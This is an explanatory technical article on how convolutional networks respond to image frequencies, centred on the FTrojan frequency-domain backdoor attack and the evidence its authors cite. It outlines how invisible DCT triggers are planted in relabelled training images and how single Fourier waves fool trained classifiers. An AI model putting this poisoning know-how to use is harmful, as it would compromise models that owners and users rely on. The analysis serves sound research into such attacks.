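# How convolutional neural networks respond to image frequencies, and why they can learn triggers hidden in them

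## Image frequency, response frequency and the claim about triggers

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model used mostly to recognise what an image shows. It takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Any grid of pixels is also a sum of wave patterns, some broad and smooth, others fine and rapid. Researchers have used this description to explain some odd behaviour of CNNs, for instance that they can classify images correctly from fine detail that people barely notice.

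Attackers can use the same description. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) presents FTrojan, which plants a hidden weakness in a CNN by altering a few wave patterns in some of its training images. The paper argues that the method works because CNNs readily learn such patterns, and it cites four earlier papers as evidence. How well those papers support this claim depends partly on what each one means by "frequency".

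### An image as a sum of waves

Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness values 110, 120, 90 and 60, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Four patterns are enough to build this or any other row of four pixels. A pattern's coefficient measures how much of that pattern the row contains. We calculate it by multiplying the row by the pattern pixel by pixel, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the pattern's squared values.

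| Pattern | Coefficient | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (constant) | (110 + 120 + 90 + 60) / 4 = 95 | 4 × 95² = 36,100 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 (one cycle) | (110 − 90) / 2 = 10 | 2 × 10² = 200 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 (one cycle, shifted by a pixel) | (120 − 60) / 2 = 30 | 2 × 30² = 1,800 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 (two cycles) | (110 − 120 + 90 − 60) / 4 = 5 | 4 × 5² = 100 |

Adding the weighted patterns gives back the row exactly. For example, the first pixel is 95 + 10 + 0 + 5 = 110. The energies in the last column add up to 38,200, the sum of the squared pixel values, so the table shows how the row's total energy is divided among the patterns.

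Raising the last coefficient from 5 to 8 changes the row to 113, 117, 93, 57. Every pixel changes, but none by more than three levels. Similarly, brightening only the first pixel by 4 changes three of the four coefficients. Frequency triggers rely on the fact that a change to a few coefficients is spread over many pixels, and vice versa.

For a whole image the patterns are stripes that can run at any angle. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes their coefficients for an image of N by N pixels:

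$$X(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_2=0}^{N-1}x(n_1,n_2)\,e^{-2\pi i(k_1n_1+k_2n_2)/N}$$

Here $x(n_1,n_2)$ is the value of one pixel, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ count the cycles down and across the image, with values above N/2 standing for negative counts. The length of the pair, $f=\sqrt{k_1^2+k_2^2}$, is the image frequency of the stripes, which measures how fast brightness varies from one pixel to its neighbours. Each coefficient is a complex number because it records both how strong the stripes are and where they start. In the four-pixel row, the numbers 10 and 30 together gave this information. Since pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients come in mirror pairs, so a single real wave normally occupies two positions in the transform.

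The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format uses, does the same work with cosines only, so its coefficients are ordinary real numbers:

$$X(k_1,k_2)=c(k_1)\,c(k_2)\sum_{n_1=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_2=0}^{N-1}x(n_1,n_2)\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{2N}$$

In the usual scaling, $c(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and every other $c(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$, so the coefficients have the same total energy as the pixels. FTrojan works on blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. In the grid of coefficients, position (0, 0) holds the average brightness and position (31, 31) the finest checkered pattern. None of the cosines is zero at any pixel of such a block, so changing one coefficient alters all 1,024 pixels. The changes are small. On small images, FTrojan uses a strength of 30. Adding that much to one coefficient changes each pixel value in that channel by at most about 1.9 levels, and the typical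 (root-mean-square) change is 0.9.

Both transforms are reversible, which makes filtering easy. Low-pass filtering sets all coefficients above some cutoff frequency to zero and converts the rest back into pixels, leaving a blurred image. High-pass filtering keeps only the coefficients above the cutoff, leaving fine texture and outlines. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) defines the cutoff with a square region of the transform, while *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a circle, so a "bandwidth of 8" in the first paper and a "radius of 8" in the second cover different sets of coefficients.

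### Where natural images have their energy

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, so slow waves dominate. Das, Fotiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Image generation with shortest path diffusion*, measured this for two standard collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet is larger and more varied, and they shrank its images to 64 by 64 pixels. They averaged the power (the squared size of the coefficients) over the training images and fitted a curve $1/f^m$. The exponent m was 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.05 for ImageNet, close to the inverse-square law that earlier work on natural images had established. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a steeper fall for ImageNet, with an exponent of 2.46.

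With an exponent of 2, a wave with 16 cycles across the image has 1/256 of the power of a wave with one cycle, and with an exponent of 2.46 it has about 1/900. There are many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones, which offsets part of the fall in power, but not most of it. Under an exact inverse-square law, the lowest fifth of the frequencies in a 32 by 32 image would hold roughly three quarters of the energy, excluding average brightness. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes that DCT coefficients also shrink quickly as frequency rises.

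"High" and "low" are relative terms, as Yin and colleagues say explicitly. They treat random pixel noise as a high-frequency disturbance, even though it has equal energy at all frequencies, because a far larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Fog and changes of contrast are at the low end. Equating high frequencies with edges is also a simplification. A sharp edge contributes high frequencies, but a broad, blurry one has much of its energy in the low band, as *The Shape of Events* points out.

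### Convolutional networks and backdoor triggers

A CNN's basic operation is to slide a small filter, often a 3 by 3 grid of weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, and the sums form a new grid. A simple nonlinear step follows, such as setting negative values to zero. Further layers apply more filters to the new grids, and the last layers turn the result into class scores.

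The weights start out random. Training feeds the network labelled images in small batches, computes a loss (a measure of how far the scores are from the correct labels), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Any pattern that helps predict the label can lower the loss, even one that a person would consider irrelevant or never notice.

A backdoor attack takes advantage of this. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. If the attack works, a network trained on the mixture classifies ordinary images normally but assigns the chosen class to any image that contains the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test images that get the chosen label once the attacker has added the trigger, and the clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without it.

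In BadNets, an early attack of this kind, the trigger can be a small square stamped on the image, which a person looking through the training data may well spot. FTrojan instead converts each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, applies the DCT to the colour channels, and adds a fixed amount to two coefficients in each block, one in the middle of the frequency range and one at the top. It then converts the image back into pixels. Wang, Yao and colleagues chose the colour channels because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness. The attacker needs access to part of the training data but does not need to know anything about the network's weights.

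### Response frequency

Two of the four papers that FTrojan cites use "frequency" for something other than a property of images. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn that they mean "response frequency NOT image (or input) frequency", and define both.

Their examples of image frequency are an image of constant brightness, which contains only the frequency zero, and a sharp edge, which adds high frequencies. For response frequency, they use a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. The network is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_{784})$ that takes 784 brightness values and returns 0 or 1. The Fourier transform of $f$ has one frequency axis for each pixel. A large component at high frequency on the axis of pixel $i$ means that the output can change sharply when that pixel's brightness changes a little. This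 is one way to describe adversarial examples, which are images in which a tiny, deliberate alteration flips the network's answer.

The full transform of such a function is far too large to compute, since the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure it along a single line. They take the direction in which the training images vary most (the first principal component) and reduce every image to its position along that direction. The label then becomes a function of one variable, and its Fourier transform describes how rapidly the label changes along the line. Two images with very different amounts of fine detail can have the same position on this line.

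Image frequency and response frequency can vary independently, as the four-pixel row shows. Suppose a rule outputs the coefficient of the fastest pattern, $(x_0-x_1+x_2-x_3)/4$. It depends only on the highest image frequency, but its output changes linearly with each pixel's brightness, so its response frequency is about as low as possible. Now suppose a rule rounds the average brightness to a whole number and outputs 1 if that number is odd and 0 if it is even. This rule depends only on the lowest image frequency, but its output flips each time the rounded average changes by one, so its response frequency is very high.

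The main finding of the two papers, the frequency principle, is that networks tend to fit low response frequencies before high ones. This does not imply that networks learn coarse shapes before fine texture, or that a trigger at the top of the image spectrum should be hard to learn, because those claims concern image frequencies. A rule such as "if this one coefficient is unusually large, answer class 8" can require only a gradual change in the network's response, however fine the image pattern the coefficient measures.

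The other paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018), also measures the label as a function of position along the first principal component. However, its wording makes it easier to confuse response frequency with image frequency. Its experiments measure response frequency, but it explains why networks do well on new data by comparing their preference for low frequencies with the low-frequency character of "natural signals (e.g., image and sound)", which involves image frequency.

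### The argument behind FTrojan

Wang, Yao and colleagues argue in two steps. They first claim that a small change to one DCT coefficient becomes a tiny change spread over a large area of the image, which people rarely notice, particularly at middle and high frequencies. The arithmetic of the DCT supports the claim about size and spread, and changes of one or two brightness levels are hard to see in most images.

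The paper acknowledges that if the trigger's energy is spread so thinly that people miss it, the network might miss it too. The second step is meant to rule this out. The paper says researchers have recently observed that CNNs "can recognize and memorize" features in the frequency domain of images "due to the convolution operator". For this it cites the studies by Yin and colleagues and by Wang, Wu and colleagues, *Frequency Principle* by Xu and colleagues, and the earlier paper by Xu, Zhang and Xiao.

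The sentence changed in the version published at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision. *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, says that research "has provided evidence that frequency-domain triggers" are "recognizable and learnable by CNNs", and cites the same four papers. The new sentence no longer mentions the convolution operator, so it claims less about the cause. But it makes a stronger claim about the evidence, even though none of the four papers plants a trigger in training data and tests whether a network learns it.

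The four citations also fit the original wording unevenly. The studies by Yin and by Wang and Wu concern image frequency, and Wang and Wu's also deals with memorisation. The two papers on the frequency principle concern response frequency. They are poor support for an explanation based on convolution, because both report the same order of learning in fully connected networks, which lack the sliding filters of CNNs. FTrojan's own experiments are better evidence than any of the four citations that CNNs can learn such a trigger, since the default trigger succeeded on more than 99% of test images in all five data sets, but they do not explain why CNNs can learn it.

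The claim therefore combines several questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others. For example, noise at a certain frequency might cause a network to make many errors even though the network never relied on that frequency to recognise anything.

- **Does convolution favour single frequencies?** The phrase "due to the convolution operator" requires that something about sliding a small filter over an image makes individual waves easy to pick out. Much of this is a question for mathematics.

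- **Do trained models react to them?** Researchers can add one wave at a time to test images and count the extra errors.

- **Do models use them to classify?** Here the test is to filter images so that only some frequencies remain, and to check whether accuracy stays above chance.

- **When in training do models learn them?** A trigger has to compete with the ordinary features of the images, so the order of learning may decide how many altered images an attacker needs. Memorisation belongs here as well, because a network that has to fit arbitrary labels may draw on different frequencies from one that learns real classes.

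- **Can an attacker tie a label to one?** The direct test is to plant triggers in chosen frequency bands, with everything else held constant, and compare the attack success rates.

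## What convolution does to the frequencies of an image

FTrojan attributes CNNs' ability to learn its triggers to "the convolution operator". A convolution handles each wave in an image separately, and this is mathematically exact. It is less clear that this makes a wave easier to learn, because that also depends on how training sets the filters and on the layers that are not convolutions.

### A filter rescales each wave

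Take a row of N pixels and let the filter wrap around, so that the first pixel follows the last one. A filter with weights $h_0,\dots,h_{K-1}$ produces the output $y(n)=\sum_k h_k\,x(n+k)$. Now let the row be a single wave with m cycles, $x(n)=e^{iwn}$, where $w=2\pi m/N$. Then

$$y(n)=\sum_k h_k\,e^{iw(n+k)}=\Big(\sum_k h_k\,e^{iwk}\Big)e^{iwn}=H(w)\,x(n)$$

The output is the same wave multiplied by $H(w)$, a complex number that does not depend on the position n. The size of $H(w)$ sets how much the filter strengthens or weakens the wave, and its angle sets how far the wave shifts along the row. Any row is a sum of waves, so the filter multiplies each Fourier coefficient by the $H(w)$ for its frequency and never moves energy from one frequency to another. This is the convolution theorem, which also holds for two-dimensional images.

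The filter [1, 1]/2 averages each pixel with its neighbour. Its response is $(1+e^{iw})/2$, which has size $|\cos(w/2)|$. This is 1 for constant brightness and falls to 0 for the fastest wave, at $w=\pi$, so the filter passes low frequencies. The filter [1, −1] subtracts the neighbour instead. Its response has size $2|\sin(w/2)|$, which rises from 0 to 2, so it passes high frequencies. Here is what the two filters do to the four-pixel row from the previous section:

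| Row | Pixels | Constant | One cycle | One cycle, shifted | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110, 120, 90, 60 | 95 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| After [1, 1]/2 | 115, 105, 75, 85 | 95 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| After [1, −1] | −10, 30, 30, −50 | 0 | −20 | 40 | 10 |

The filters both shift and rescale the one-cycle wave, which takes up two columns. Averaging halves its original energy of 2,000 to 1,000, and subtraction doubles it to 4,000, as the formulas predict for $w=\pi/2$.

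A short filter cannot isolate one wave, because $H(w)$ is a sum of only a few terms and changes gradually with $w$. In a row of 32 pixels, for example, the averaging filter removes the 16-cycle wave but lets through 10% of the 15-cycle wave's amplitude.

A colour image has three coefficients at each frequency, one per channel. A convolutional layer multiplies these by a small matrix, with a separate matrix for each frequency. The first convolution can therefore move FTrojan's change between colour channels, but the change stays at approximately its own frequency. For example, FTrojan's finest cosine pattern completes 15.5 cycles across a 32-pixel block, so almost all of its energy falls on the Fourier waves with 15 and 16 cycles.

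### Beyond the first layer

The theorem covers only linear operations, and CNNs apply a nonlinear step after most convolutions. For example, setting negative values to zero turns the row 1, 0, −1, 0, which is a one-cycle wave, into 1, 0, 0, 0, which also contains a constant and a two-cycle wave. So from the second layer on, filters act on grids whose frequencies no longer correspond one to one with the image's. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore warn that interpreting a filter as a frequency filter may make sense only in the first layer.

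They modified each first-layer weight of a trained CIFAR-10 network by adding ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours. This evens out differences between adjacent weights, so the filters respond less to high frequencies. They then attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds adversarial examples by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. With ρ = 1 and pixel changes of at most 3% of the brightness range, accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. A network trained on adversarial examples did better on both, with 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on unaltered images.

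The 22-point drop is consistent with the network needing the high frequencies that its first layer used to pass. But the formula also makes a uniform filter nine times as strong when ρ = 1, and the later layers were not retrained for this change, which may explain some of the drop.

### The input changes that disturb a network most

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for the small change to an image that alters a CNN's internal values most. By the convolution theorem, a stack of convolutions without nonlinear steps multiplies each frequency by its own matrix. For a fixed amount of energy, the change with the largest effect is therefore a single Fourier wave, at the frequency whose matrix amplifies its input most and in the right mix of colours.

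The proof assumes filters that wrap around and move one pixel at a time. The result survives skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which at test time only rescale and shift values. It weakens when a filter moves two or more pixels at a time. Every second pixel of the row 1, −1, 1, −1 is 1, 1, so a layer that skips pixels cannot distinguish the fastest wave from constant brightness. With steps of two pixels, the most sensitive direction can be a mix of four waves.

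These propositions hold for any filter weights, including random ones, so they do not establish which frequency has the largest effect. They apply only to values inside the network. The final layer, which computes the class scores, is usually not a convolution, so the change that most affects a particular score may not be a single wave.

Real networks nevertheless proved very sensitive to single waves. Tsuzuku and Sato searched for the most damaging frequency, added the same wave of that frequency to every test image, and counted how many predictions changed. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 10 levels out of 255, the waves changed between 51% and 82% of predictions for four CNN designs. Random noise with the same limit changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, one wave used against all four networks changed 35% to 50% of predictions, compared with 8% to 12% for noise.

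Changing one pixel by up to the full 255 levels had almost no effect on any data set. For CIFAR-10 images, comparing this change with a wave is fairly even, because a wave that peaks at 10 levels has about as much energy as changing one pixel by 226 levels.

On MNIST, three of the four CNNs were exceptions and changed fewer than 0.5% of their predictions, even with a limit of 30 levels. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that some designs are more resistant because their max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window, mix frequencies. But the standard version of VGG, one of the more vulnerable designs on CIFAR-10, also has max-pooling, so this is at best part of the explanation.

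A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units is the most useful comparison for FTrojan's claim. On most data sets, it was not particularly sensitive to any frequency and resisted single waves better than the CNNs did. This suggests that the architecture matters as well as the images. On ImageNet, the most damaging waves were in the middle of the frequency range. Yin and colleagues charted this dependence on frequency in more detail with their Fourier heat maps.

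### Which rule training selects

A network can be sensitive to a wave without having learned to use it. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) address learning more directly by studying networks without nonlinear steps. However many layers such a network has, it computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_n\beta(n)x(n)$. Fully connected networks and convolutional networks with filters as wide as the image can both produce any set of weights β. When there are more pixels than training images, many choices of β typically classify every training image correctly. Since both architectures can produce all of these choices, the architecture can only affect which of them training finds.

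Their theorem concerns two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, that some linear rule separates, and training by gradient descent on the loss $e^{-y f(x)}$. It assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. Every rule under comparison must satisfy $y\sum_n\beta(n)x(n)\ge 1$ for each training image. Apart from overall scale, training then leads to the following:

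- A fully connected network of any depth finds the β with the smallest ordinary length, $\|\beta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_n\beta(n)^2}$.
- A network with one convolutional layer and a final layer finds the β whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|\hat\beta\|_1=\sum_k|\hat\beta(k)|$.
- With L layers in total, the convolutional network reaches a stationary point of $\sum_k|\hat\beta(k)|^{2/L}$ under the same constraints. This penalty pushes harder towards zero coefficients as L grows.

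The difference arises because gradient descent on this loss tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. By the convolution theorem, $\hat\beta(k)$ is a product of one coefficient from each layer. If two factors $u$ and $v$ have product $b$, then $u^2+v^2$ is at least $2|b|$, with equality when the factors have equal magnitude. The minimum sum of squared weights for two layers is therefore $2\sum_k|\hat\beta(k)|$. In a fully connected network, the minimum depends only on the length of $\beta$, not its direction.

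Suppose the only training image has two frequency coefficients, 3 and 4, and the required output is 1. The rule's coefficients must then satisfy $3b_1+4b_2=1$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (3/25, 4/25), which uses both frequencies in proportion to their strength. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1/4), which totals 0.25 compared with 0.28 for the first solution. This sparse solution drops the first frequency because a unit of weight there adds only 3 to the output, while a unit on the second adds 4.

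This gives some support to FTrojan's explanation, because a rule that detects a trigger from one coefficient is very sparse in frequency. However, the theorem describes a bias towards using few frequencies, not towards high ones. In the example, the rule used the stronger coefficient, which in a photograph would usually be a low frequency. With more than two layers, the network might settle on the weaker frequency instead, since (1/3, 0) is also a stationary point.

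Besides convolution, the size of the starting weights can affect sparsity. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves the classification result with fewer assumptions and also treats regression, where the outputs must match given numbers. In regression, very small starting weights lead towards a weighted version of the sparse solution, and large ones lead towards a weighted version of the least-squares solution.

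### Small filters

CNNs in practice mostly use filters much narrower than the image, and Gunasekar and colleagues note that this could change the result. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated by how much for two-layer linear networks. Let $R_K(\beta)$ be the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β on a row of D pixels with filters of width K. For image-wide filters it equals $2\|\hat\beta\|_1$, as before. For any width it satisfies

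$$2\sqrt{D/K}\,\|\beta\|_2\;\le\;R_K(\beta)\;\le\;2\sqrt{D}\,\|\beta\|_2$$

So with a three-pixel filter, the penalty is within a factor of $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ of the ordinary length, up to a constant. The sum of absolute values of 1,024 coefficients, by contrast, can be as much as 32 times their ordinary length. Small filters therefore remove most of the pressure towards sparsity, at least in two-layer linear networks.

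For two-pixel filters, they also give the exact cost:

$$R_2(\beta)=2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\;\sum_{d=0}^{D-1}\frac{|\hat\beta(d)|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi d/D)}}$$

When α is close to 1, low frequencies are easier for the network to use, and when it is close to −1, high frequencies are. These extremes correspond to the filters [1, 1] and [1, −1], and which one is favoured depends on the training data. With a single training image, the formula favours the low-pass filter, [1, 1], if the sum of the products of neighbouring pixel values is positive, which it always is for ordinary brightness values. The sum can be negative if preprocessing has removed the average brightness and the remaining detail alternates from pixel to pixel.

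Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, predict instead that small filters bias a network towards high frequencies. They rely on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter concentrated on a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. A filter with a single nonzero weight, for example, responds equally to all of them. They infer that shrinking the filters moves energy into the high frequencies, and that this affects the whole network.

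The principle implies that a filter's response spreads across frequencies, which shifts it towards high frequencies only if it would otherwise sit at low ones. For a filter that starts at high frequencies, the same argument predicts a downward shift. The 2020 proof also relies on a false bound, that when several filters are applied in succession, their combined low-frequency share of energy is at most the product of their separate shares. On a row of four pixels, the filter [1, 1] has half of its energy at frequency zero. Two such filters in succession have two thirds of their energy there, while the bound allows only a quarter. The experiments are therefore the best test of the prediction.

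Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. The smaller the filters, the larger the share of the learned rule's energy at high frequencies, and three hidden layers strengthened the effect. Locally connected networks, which look at equally small windows but learn separate weights for each position, had less energy at high frequencies, so sharing weights across positions also matters. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five data sets in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*. MNIST and its clothing counterpart FashionMNIST behaved differently from the others, which the paper attributes to their lack of useful high-frequency detail.

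In another experiment, which comes close to planting a trigger, Caro and colleagues drew a random pattern of Fourier coefficients for each CIFAR-10 class and added it faintly to every training and test image of that class. A network that learns these patterns can score far above its usual accuracy. When each pattern occupied a random 10% of the coefficients, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% for small-filter CNNs with nonlinear steps, from 52.4% to 87.2% for CNNs with image-wide filters, and only from 48.5% to 54.9% for fully connected networks.

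They then confined the patterns to one frequency band and trained linear networks. With low-frequency patterns, every network reached at least 99.8%. The other two bands separated the architectures (accuracy in per cent):

| Linear network | Hidden layers | No pattern | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 1 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Convolutional, small filters | 3 | 42.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
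| Convolutional, image-wide filters | 1 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Convolutional, image-wide filters | 3 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | 1 | about 41 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | about 41 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

The columns cannot be compared with each other, because the high-band patterns were a hundred times weaker than the middle-band ones to account for the weaker high frequencies in photographs. Within each column, small shared filters have a large advantage, especially with three hidden layers.

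Sparsity in frequency does not account for this advantage. The sparsity theorem covers the networks with image-wide filters, but those gained at most 1.6 points in these two bands. The small-filter networks were also the least sparse when Caro and colleagues trained single-hidden-layer versions on ordinary images. The absolute Fourier coefficients of their learned rules added up to 2,623 on average, compared with 2,232 for fully connected networks and 1,598 for networks with image-wide filters, although the rules' ordinary lengths were similar. Small shared filters must have some other effect, perhaps on how quickly gradient descent picks up a faint pattern.

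### Nonlinear networks and the limits of the explanation

The high-frequency tilt also appears in larger nonlinear networks, where researchers have to infer it from adversarial examples. In the 2024 tests on ImageNet models, Caro and colleagues found that the alterations that fooled convolutional networks had more high-frequency energy than those that fooled vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and use little or no convolution. These designs also differ in many other ways, so the 2020 paper provides a cleaner test. In it, Caro and colleagues removed weight sharing from only the first layer of small transformers, and the alterations that fooled these networks shifted to lower frequencies.

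The training images may matter at least as much as the filters. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, add a penalty on squared weights, which engineers call weight decay, to a linear network's loss. In the simplest case, with one layer and squared error, the penalty multiplies the rule's coefficient at each frequency by about

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau+\lambda}$$

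where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and λ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 100λ for a wave with one cycle, an inverse-square spectrum gives about 0.39λ for a wave with 16 cycles. The first coefficient keeps 99% of its size and the second only 28%.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea on nonlinear CNNs by measuring how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change along each wave. In networks with image-wide filters, more layers and more weight decay brought this sensitivity closer to the spectrum of the training images. VGG networks, which have small filters, were generally most sensitive to low frequencies after training on natural images, but adding layers did not clearly have the predicted effect. The predictions could fail in networks with skip connections. Networks trained on images without low frequencies stayed sensitive to those frequencies, which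 the linear theory does not predict.

This is consistent with the tilt that Caro and colleagues report, because a CNN can react most to low frequencies and still react more to high ones than a fully connected network does. The formula also implies that a trigger pattern added to some of the training images raises the variance at its own frequency, so the penalty suppresses that frequency less than it would in clean data.

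Frequency triggers do not depend on convolution to be learnable, because a fully connected network can represent every linear rule that a convolutional one can, including a rule that reads a trigger's coefficient. In the experiments with hidden patterns, fully connected networks learned the low-frequency ones almost perfectly, and with nonlinear steps they gained 11 points when the patterns occupied 20% of the coefficients. A later section covers attacks on models without convolutions, which test this point with actual triggers.

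CNNs also learn triggers that are nothing like a wave, such as the small square in BadNets, whose energy is spread over most of the spectrum.

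## How accuracy changes when single frequencies are disturbed

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies a trained network reacts to most by adding one wave at a time to test images and counting the errors. The mathematics of convolution does not determine those frequencies. FTrojan cites their results as evidence that CNNs can recognise frequency patterns, although the networks had not been trained on images with these waves added.

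### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows a model's error rate for each wave. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. For a frequency (i, j), take the wave $U_{i,j}$, a grid of real numbers whose Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and its mirror position. Scale it to unit norm, so that its squared values add up to 1.
2. Add the wave to a test image X with a fixed strength v and a random sign r, which is 1 or −1. The altered image is $\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. In a colour image, do this independently for each channel.
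3. Repeat this for many test images and record the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Plot this error rate at position (i, j), with the lowest frequencies in the centre of the chart.

Randomly flipping the wave's sign swaps its peaks and troughs, so the result depends less on where the stripes start. Mirrored positions on the chart represent the same wave, so a 32 by 32 chart has 1,024 points but only 514 different waves.

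All the waves have the same norm, but the high-frequency ones are much larger relative to what photographs contain at those frequencies. Under the inverse-square law, a photograph's 16-cycle wave has one-sixteenth the amplitude of its one-cycle wave, so adding the same amount to each produces a relative change 16 times as large in the 16-cycle wave.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set v to 4, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Over 32 by 32 pixels, this changes each channel by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of 4/32 = 0.125, or 32 levels out of 255. The stripes are plainly visible, but people can still recognise the image. FTrojan's change to a single coefficient has a typical size of 0.9 levels, which is 34 times weaker.

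The CIFAR-10 model was a Wide ResNet-28-10, a CNN with skip connections, and each error rate is an average over 1,000 test images. After normal training, the model was sensitive to disturbances at all but the lowest frequencies. *AugMix* (2019) reports the same pattern for its own baseline model, with error rates above 80% at high frequencies, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten classes.

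Some waves reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set from 76% to below 30% at v = 15.7, a typical change of 18 levels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. At v = 24, or 27 levels, some waves reduced it to below 10%, although the pictures remained recognisable. An attacker can add such a wave without knowing the model's weights.

This ImageNet chart again shows fragility at all but the lowest frequencies, but it covers only waves with up to 31 cycles in each direction, out of a possible 112. The paper's chart of the full spectrum, at v = 40, shows an error rate of at least 95% over a large area around the centre. That fits Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that mid-range waves were the most damaging on ImageNet. The finest patterns therefore don't always do the most damage, even though the CIFAR-10 chart might suggest that they do.

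### How training moves the fragile region

Yin and colleagues compared the normal CIFAR-10 model with one trained on images with Gaussian noise (an independent random change to every pixel) and one trained on adversarial examples. Disturbing high frequencies caused far fewer errors in these two models than in the normal one, but disturbing the very lowest frequencies caused more.

They checked this with random noise limited to a band of frequencies, this time with a norm of 8. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, those in a 3 by 3 square of the transform, the normal model made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the normal model.

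These differences help to explain how the models cope with more realistic disturbances. CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark that applies 15 common corruptions, such as blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the severities:

| Test images | Normal training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
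| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 71 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 95 |

Blur and pixelation count as high-frequency disturbances, like noise, while fog and contrast count as low-frequency ones. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points but lowered it by 25 points on contrast and 18 on fog. According to Yin and colleagues, a model trained on noisy images learns to disregard high frequencies and depends more on low ones, so low-frequency disturbances hurt it more.

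The low-pass column supports this explanation. A filter removes the high frequencies from every image that model receives, in both training and testing, so it has to rely on low frequencies. It too improved on noise, blur and pixelation and got worse on contrast and fog.

AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. It is a mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast transformations because the benchmark tests those directly. The resulting model did worse than the normal one only on pixelation. On ImageNet, its heat map had the largest area of low error around the centre. A model can therefore become more robust to high-frequency disturbances without becoming less robust to low-frequency ones.

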